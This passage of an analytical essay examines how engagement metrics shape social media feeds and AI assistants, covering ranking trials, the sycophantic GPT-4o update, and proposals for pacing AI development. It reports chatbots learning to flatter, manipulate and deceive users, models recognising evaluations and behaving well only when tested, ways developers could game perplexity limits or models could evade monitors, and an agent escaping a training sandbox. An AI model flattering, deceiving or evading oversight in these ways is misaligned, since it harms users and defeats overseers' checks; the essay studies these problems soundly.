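Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, equal to roughly two and a half years of its long-term rise in the United States. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The study had ten main outcomes, so one small positive result could be luck. But a ten-day trial on X had found a fall of 2.1 points, and a trial that asked people to follow news outlets from the other side had found a fall of about one point.

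Among people using these feeds, an index of positive experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 SD, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news can upset people and that posts contradicting their preconceptions can be unpleasant. Both rankings also replaced some posts with ones from accounts people didn't follow. The trial found no effect on well-being, and Add News didn't detectably improve people's knowledge of the news.

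Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X, where only Diverse Approval reduced it. The increase is surprising if X's own ranking already maximises time spent. It suggests that at least one platform could have made its feed less divisive without reducing the time people spent on it.

The ranking that moved toxic posts down as well as constructive ones up looks like the best candidate, since it reduced polarisation without clearly worsening the experience users reported. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) had earlier found that readers also thought better of comment sections ranked in this way. But people could learn to write hostile posts in curious, compassionate language. The researchers ran into a similar problem when they planned to reward nuance, and dropped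 the measure because the software was mostly rewarding long comments.

Of the more than 17,000 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the trial's final survey, although dropout didn't differ between the groups. The extension also worked only on computers, while most social media use is on phones. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to post differently, as Polish parties said they did after Facebook's 2018 change.

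### Does the quick metric predict the slow outcome?

Most companies can't wait six months before every launch, but they can check past experiments to see whether the two-week metric pointed the same way as the later outcome. Netflix did this with 200 A/B tests. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) reports that predictions from 14 days of data agreed with results after 63 days 95% of the time, but only 79% of the launches that the predictions favoured were right by the later measure.

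An overall match can also hide a group for whom the quick metric is misleading. Suppose a video app starts playing the next video automatically:

| Users | Share of all users | Minutes a day after two weeks | Say the app is worth their time after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 80% | +1 | +2 points |
| Heavy | 20% | +4 | −5 points |
| Everyone | 100% | +1.6 | +0.6 points |

Heavy users make up a fifth of the app's users and account for half of the total increase in minutes, but they end up less satisfied. Because minutes and satisfaction both rise overall, the app's analysts would still conclude that minutes are a good guide to satisfaction.

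PROXIMA is a method for grading a quick metric on past experiments:

reliability = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F)

*C* is the correlation between the effects on the quick metric and on the slow outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *D* is the share of experiments in which the two moved in the same direction. *F*, the fragility rate, is the share of user groups in which the quick metric moved in the opposite direction to the slow outcome measured across all users. A metric no better than chance would score 0.5. On a set of advertising data, the best quick metric scored 0.6 × 0.71 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.87 = 0.80. On data from a short-video app, the best scored 0.62, because its fragility rate was 68%.

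Looking at groups separately is a good idea, but this definition misses the heavy users in the table. Their minutes rose, and so did satisfaction among all users, so PROXIMA would not flag a conflict. To catch the problem, analysts have to compare each group's minutes with that group's later satisfaction. Amudala used satisfaction among all users instead because it matches what people see when they decide whether to launch.

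The reported success rate of 98.4% is also less impressive than it sounds. Amudala had no archive of real experiments, so he simulated 80 of them, 50 by splitting a single advertising trial into random slices. The slow outcome improved in 79 of the 80, so launching everything would have been right just as often, and following the best quick metrics did mean launching everything. In the video data, the "slow" outcome was itself total watch time or retention, so a high score wouldn't show that users were better off.

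A company with real records could run a much better test. It would need to include changes that turned out badly, choose a long-term outcome close to its stated value, and repeat the test after teams start working towards the short-term metric.

### What failed, and what worked but went unused

Surveys of overall satisfaction have mostly failed as a day-to-day target. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook compared users of its new MSI-based feed with a group who hadn't received it. The number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating was 0.5% higher with the new feed, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being. These results are some evidence against the complaints about feed quality that Facebook's data scientists heard the same year, but they also show how little survey responses shift even after a huge change. An internal document called such surveys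 "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Narrower questions work better as targets. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but would struggle to raise teenagers' general well-being.

Optional controls fail because, as with Instagram's break reminder, hardly anyone uses them. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The few people who use controls still provide useful information. Meta notes that some users like a post and then ask to see fewer like it, a preference that like counts don't capture. In a Facebook test, a ranking that factored in people closing posts raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Groups can abuse these tools by reporting opponents' posts together, so some platforms limit how much weight such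 reports carry.

Chronological feeds also had disappointing results in the 2020 trials. They reduced use without reducing polarisation, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Facebook's usual ranking penalised low quality as well as rewarding engagement, and the chronological feed did neither.

Facebook's first attempt to demote posts that users considered "bad for the world" is the clearest case of something that worked but went unused. Executives shelved it because people opened Facebook less often. Meta kept the newer ranking for Reels, which uses much the same technique but increased engagement and retention. Meta describes retention as a "tier 0" metric, apparently its highest rank. Users' answers now influence which video comes next, but Meta still seems to decide whether to keep using those answers by how much people use the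 product.

Meta also still reports its progress in terms of how much people use its products. In *2026* (2026), a post about how AI benefits its business, Meta wrote that better ranking had raised views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook by 7% in the last quarter of 2025, and that time spent on video in the United States had grown by a double-digit percentage over the year.

Published trials probably make the conflict between satisfaction and use look rarer than it is. Meta and Kuaishou chose to publicise tests in which both went up, while the public learned about the "bad for the world" test from a leak.

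## Are AI assistants being optimised for the same kind of target?

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes its own answers, whereas a feed ranks other people's posts. Optimising an assistant for users' reactions therefore changes what it tells people and how it treats them. One risk is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

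### Two ways users shape an assistant

Developers can train a model on people's reactions to its answers. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI can train the model to write more answers like the ones people approved of. Developers can also use reactions to decide whether to launch a new version, by A/B testing it on a small share of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company looks at in these tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

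The training method is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. As in a feed's ranking formula, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

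Suppose somebody shows an assistant a weak business plan. An honest answer would score 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one would score 0.6 and 0.9. Helpfulness has a weight of 1 throughout:

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.14 |

With the higher weight on approval, the model learns to flatter, although nobody has reduced the weight on helpfulness.

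### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025 the default model in ChatGPT was GPT-4o. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already stated that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune reported at the time.

That April, OpenAI combined several changes into one update, including better memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

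The update then went through the usual checks. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour, and the A/B tests suggested users liked it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who try each new model by hand reported it felt "slightly off".

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see a problem, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

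OpenAI writes that the updated model, besides paying compliments, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. These are serious faults in a product that people had begun to use for personal advice, a use that OpenAI admits had not been a primary focus.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and, in some cases, let volunteers try new models early. The commitment on launches matters most because it lets an objection stop a launch even when no metric supports it.

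### The candidate called HH

The New York Times later found that return visits had also played a part. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on the newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, said that in early 2023 the company began tracking how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial among researchers, who asked why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

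For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

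This account differs from OpenAI's on whether staff had specifically raised sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged it, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, managers had a more specific warning than "slightly off".

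OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version from late March. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described as too sycophantic. An A/B test compares a new model with the current one, so it can't reveal a fault that both share, and going back one version doesn't remove that fault.

GG was again the default model, and OpenAI didn't replace it with GPT-5 until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reports like these can't show how many of those people would have had a crisis anyway, or how much any one version contributed.

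The HH launch is a clear case of metrics overriding a stated value. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery and its own specialists had doubts about the model, but managers gave more weight to the metrics and launched it. The case is weaker evidence of drift, because managers considered the objection openly and reversed the decision within days. They seem to have believed that if users liked the model, it must be serving them well, which is closer to surrogation.

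### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that this kind of training could go badly wrong. They took small chatbots that already had safety training and trained them further through conversations with users simulated by other language models. In each round, the chatbot learned from the users' approval or disapproval.

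| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

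The chatbots learned this within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background details and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everybody else sensible advice.

Standard tests often missed the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity changed little after the training, and when only 2% of users were gameable, they didn't change at all. Adding ordinary safety training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations worked better, but it could also push the chatbot towards subtler tactics. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered people away from booking.

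The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward it. The chatbots were also small by 2024 standards. But the result for the 2% is a reason not to rely on averages, because a model can be harmless to nearly everyone in a test and still do serious harm to a few.

### Training on real users

Meta later tried a similar method on actual users of its chatbot, Meta AI. They could tap a heart, called a Love Reaction, on any answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then used its score to train a chatbot, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions in a live A/B test:

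| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At the highest weight, hearts rose by 28%. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also began to say goodbye for no reason, in one case answering gibberish with "Bye!" turn after turn. People often give a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one.

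This is much milder than the manipulation in the simulations. But in the trial, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where harmful warmth would matter most. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with *retention*, defined as a new user still being active in the second week. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of their first-day answers had 8% higher odds of staying. If half of all users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 52%. But people who already like the chatbot probably both give more hearts and stay longer, so increasing the number of hearts might not improve retention.

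The goodbyes show how this can fail, because training on a signal chosen for its link to return visits led the chatbot to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and Han and colleagues warn that such tricks may reduce engagement in the long run. HH, by contrast, continued conversations too readily. Training on approval therefore doesn't always lead to longer chats, because the effect depends on when and why people click.

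### Screening new versions by return visits

A launch test normally applies much less optimisation than training, because it involves a single choice among a handful of finished models. In Meta's experiment, training took about 10,000 steps with 128 prompts each, and the software picked the best of four answers to each prompt. That makes more than a million selections, though hearts were only one of the three rewards.

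Cheaper tests would allow developers to select from many more. In September 2026 a group at Meta described one way to do this. (The first author is a different Li from the one in the Kuaishou study.) Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, explain that an A/B test of their assistant takes seven days and that teams have more candidates than test slots. They therefore built software to predict the results in advance:

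1. A classifier learns from logged conversations whether a user starts a new session within six hours.
2. Each candidate version of the assistant answers the same 4,832 test prompts, and the classifier scores the answers.
3. A formula combines the difference in scores with three other facts, such as whether the candidate is a more capable model than the current one, to predict the change in engagement over seven days.

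After finalising the formula, the team checked it against eight later experiments, which contained 113 comparisons between versions. Engagement clearly rose or fell in 68 of these. The software predicted a clear change in 75 comparisons and was right in 58. The experiments found no clear effect in the other 17, so the software never predicted the wrong direction. The classifier's score alone gave the wrong direction in 31 comparisons, all between models of different capability.

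Meta uses the predictions to decide which training checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) to A/B test and which standing instructions to promote. Most of these comparisons are between models of similar capability, where the full formula had no clear advantage over the classifier alone.

Li and colleagues write that "the optimization target is not user welfare". They point out that the six-hour measure doesn't distinguish people who came back because the assistant was useful from people who came back because it wasn't. Suppose a man asks how to claim a refund from an airline. One assistant explains every step, and he doesn't need it again that day. Another doesn't mention the form he must attach, so the airline rejects the claim and he is back within an hour. The measure counts only the second conversation as a success. Microsoft had the same problem when a bug in Bing increased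 the number of searches.

Li and colleagues write that the score should only set priorities and never decide a launch, which they leave to randomised experiments and human review. This is a real safeguard, but those experiments also measure engagement, so welfare can affect the decision only through the human reviewers, who may never see a version that the screening ranked too low to test. The paper acknowledges that the screening could discard a version that would have helped people, and that the audit can't show how often this happens.

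Screening also adds to optimisation pressure, because the best of 100 candidates usually scores much further above average than the best of five. A company that can easily score 100 versions will find one that is much better at bringing people back, whatever their reasons for returning.

### What OpenAI says it wants

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the GPT-4o episode, says the company's goal "isn't to hold your attention". OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It adds that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, though social media companies have rarely been so explicit about wanting less of people's time.

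In the same post, OpenAI says it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Zuckerberg inferred much the same about Instagram. As with Bing's count of sessions, this inference is more convincing for people who come with a task than for somebody who comes back every evening for company. The post includes no measure of whether people did what they came to do, though OpenAI said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

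Internal targets in the following months were about the number of users. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

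In December Altman declared a "code red" and asked for improvements to ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that these signals included one-click feedback, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects. Internal dashboards had also shown that using this data substantially raised the number of daily active users.

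OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). With weekly users as its main metric, the company has an incentive to choose approval over honesty when the two conflict. This doesn't prove that anyone was willing to harm users to reach the target, since making the assistant better also attracts people.

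OpenAI has sometimes made the opposite choice. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. An MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

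Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI kept the new model and let people choose a personality for it, such as "friendly" or "candid". That gives users more control, but people vulnerable to flattery may well choose one that flatters them.

### Companions and heavy users

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or partners. Conversation is their product, so it is harder to tell a user who is getting what she wants from one who can't stop. Fang and colleagues, in the study described below, cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT.

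OpenAI encountered this problem before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's language model, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Some OpenAI employees thought the arrangement was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

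*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of heavy chatbot use, run jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. People who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for how participants felt at the start.

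That result is a correlation, and someone may talk to a chatbot more because they are having a lonely month. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people better or worse off overall.

The random assignment gives stronger and more reassuring evidence. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, about 42% more than the 4.4 minutes for text. According to the joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the engaging voice didn't lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. So a design can increase use without doing harm. But 6.2 minutes a day is far less than the hours that some people in the Times's cases spent.

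OpenAI also used software to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found that emotional conversations were rare. Even among heavy users of voice mode, only a small group had them often. The company points out that platform-wide averages may hide effects on a group this small.

Such effects are hard to detect. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 users in each group would include about 70 such people per group. If the new version raised that number by a fifth, to 84, the test would miss the increase about four times out of five. The same test could easily detect a small rise in daily use across all 100,000.

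### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT carried no advertisements when OpenAI published its statement on attention in August 2025. That December, Altman's "code red" postponed the advertising plans so staff could improve the chatbot first, Fortune (2025) reported. The ads arrived in February 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers were using them by October, up from 20,000 in late August.

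Advertising revenue has also grown quickly. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion a year and said that advertising helped pay for free access to a product with more than a billion weekly users. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holidays. These figures scale a short period up to a full year, so holiday shopping inflates the latest one.

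ChatGPT may show ads below its answers to people on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. OpenAI says it labels the ads clearly, separates them from the answer and doesn't let them influence what the answer says (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026). A language model reads the conversation and suggests suitable ads, but it runs separately from the system that writes the reply, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ads then compete in an auction (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026).

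The separation matters because models can be easy to steer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 leading models. When the operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsor, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The newer paper found that users could defeat such nudges in 12 models by briefly asking for a table. Wu's experiment shows what a company could make an assistant do, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI does it.

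Keeping ads out of the answers doesn't remove the incentive to increase use. A version of ChatGPT that brings free users back more often is now worth more to OpenAI than it would have been in 2025. No public record shows that advertising revenue has changed how OpenAI trains ChatGPT or chooses between versions. The advertising business is less than a year old, and the documents that revealed Facebook's choices came out years after the company made those choices.

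### Paid work

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income, whereas Meta depends on it. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), citing TIME, puts OpenAI's revenue in August at an annual rate of about $40 billion. Even at the holiday rate of $3 billion, advertising would provide less than 8% of that. The investor-research site Sacra estimates that business customers provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic, whose coding tool Claude Code is popular with developers, had overtaken OpenAI, with revenue of more than $65 billion a year.

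Businesses that buy an AI assistant for work don't want the same things as people scrolling through a feed. A programmer can run the assistant's code and see whether it works, so flattery can't make up for a program that crashes. The employer who pays for the assistant would usually prefer the job to take less time. Each answer also uses computing power that the assistant's developer pays for, so a heavy user on a flat subscription can cost more than they pay, while showing one more post in a feed costs almost nothing. These incentives push developers towards building assistants that finish the task.

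Some of the old incentives remain. Developers also charge for access to their models by usage, so a long-winded answer can earn them more than a short one. Many work tasks also lack a quick way to check whether an answer is good. A manager who asks for comments on a strategy may be as pleased by agreement as anyone asking about a business idea. When one user mockingly proposed a soggy cereal café, GPT-4o replied that it "has potential".

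## What should AI developers be measured on and rewarded for?

The teams that build an assistant use users' ratings and return visits to guide their work. Investors, customers and journalists judge the company by other numbers, such as its revenue, its public rankings, how soon its next model comes out, and how that model scores on safety tests. A developer that promises to put safety or public benefit first can end up making decisions to improve any of these numbers instead.

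### Revenue, ranks, dates and safety scores

Revenue figures usually arrive too late to inform a launch decision, so companies rely on earlier signs of revenue, such as approval ratings and return visits, which were higher for the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Rankings give quicker results. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score that put it second, but the score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version developers could download later came 32nd. The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model.

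*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor, and the leaderboard's operator disputed parts of the paper. But picking the best of 27 versions inflates the score even if nobody tunes them for the leaderboard. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score would be about 20 points too high on average.

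Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% suggests that the model has memorised mistakes in the answer key.

Developers know about this danger but still organise their work around scores. In 2022 OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* described the law as something the company has to "grapple with". Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the company's development process as "building a hill-climbing machine", a reference to search methods that make small changes and keep the ones that raise a score. The choice of score matters more as such a process becomes more effective.

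A developer can also neglect a commitment in order to meet a release date. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. TechCrunch had already pointed out the missing report in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). Google called the release experimental and said it had already tested the model. If it had, the delay kept information from outsiders but did not make the model less safe.

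Even safety scores could conflict with a commitment to safety, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one test conversation and one real one, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at it.

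Suppose an assistant misbehaves in 5% of one kind of task, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves well in those. Its tests will show misbehaviour in only 1% of tasks. If the developer then trains the assistant until that figure reaches zero, the score won't show whether the assistant has learned to behave well everywhere or only to recognise the remaining tests.

Many AI safety plans take effect only when a model crosses a measured threshold. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that such plans rely on accurate evaluations, and that capability evaluations are "not on track" to fill that role.

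### The perplexity dispute

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began a public argument over which measurement should determine when they slow down. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

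*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) A model that gives every correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually plot the exponent, called the *loss*, which is about 1.39 in this example.

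Ben Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI published its own figures, which gave competitors some information about its progress.

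In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures a model after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant, none of which is included in the loss figure.

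Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

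These figures are strong evidence against a limit on perplexity alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, because he wanted other measurements too and had listed progress outside pretraining as a problem. The pattern may also be changing. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining figures barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but have improved greatly since GPT-5.3. If that continues, a limit on loss would restrain developers more than Kaplan's examples suggest. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of unseen text.

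A developer could also game the measure. Under a limit, it wants its model to look worse than it is, the opposite of what it wants on a leaderboard. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite.

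Anyone would notice that trick, but smaller ones could work. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 4 on a text of 1,000 words, and its developer trains it to assign ten of those words a probability of one in a trillion. The perplexity rises to 5.2, though the model is about as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues think catching this would take auditors who can read the training code and data. Even then, auditors couldn't always tell cheating from an honest change, such as a new way of splitting text into tokens.

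A limit could also redirect research. Kaplan expects that developers would pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. His concern is reasonable, because reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score, and the reward-model experiments showed how an assistant can get worse while its score improves. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an *overhang*. Someone could steal the methods, or the developer could use them all at once when the limit is relaxed.

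They still think the proposal would do good, because it would allow more time and others could improve the standard later. But they want a reasonable third party to judge whether companies comply, and Pachocki didn't name one. According to Ana Maria Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone settles these points, a company can endorse the limit without changing anything it builds.

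Kaplan would use three measurements instead of a single cap: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score would have ranked o3 correctly. But a developer could train a model to do badly on it, and a model that recognises a monitoring test could hide its ability to evade monitors. Several measures are harder to game than one, though they leave more room to argue over what to do when the results conflict.

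### Letting someone say no

After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI promised to let testers' judgement block a release even when the metrics look good. Constantin reports that in September 2026 the company went much further, pausing training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

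An internal veto is hard to sustain because a company that stops alone bears the whole cost while its rivals carry on, and because the person who objects often reports to someone with a launch date to meet. OpenAI uses this as an argument for shared rules.

Testers can also be wrong. If a third of their objections are right, two out of three vetoes delay a good product. Letting testers order two more weeks of testing, instead of a veto, would shorten those delays. It would still catch the bad launches if the extra tests addressed the testers' concerns instead of repeating tests the model had already passed.

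People who can't veto a decision need a way to reach those who can. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The company must update the employee who made the report every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. The summaries make it hard for directors to claim later that they never received a warning, although they can still ignore it.

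### Bonuses for safety

A company that bases pay on product use and launches, as Arturo Béjar said Meta did, could base bonuses on safety too. Otherwise, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests, the bonuses for use and launches would draw effort away from safety.

A safety rate that counts many small accidents can improve even in a year with a catastrophe. The drilling company Transocean, for example, owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, which exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The next year the company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, based on its incident statistics, and it paid executives safety bonuses. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to charity.

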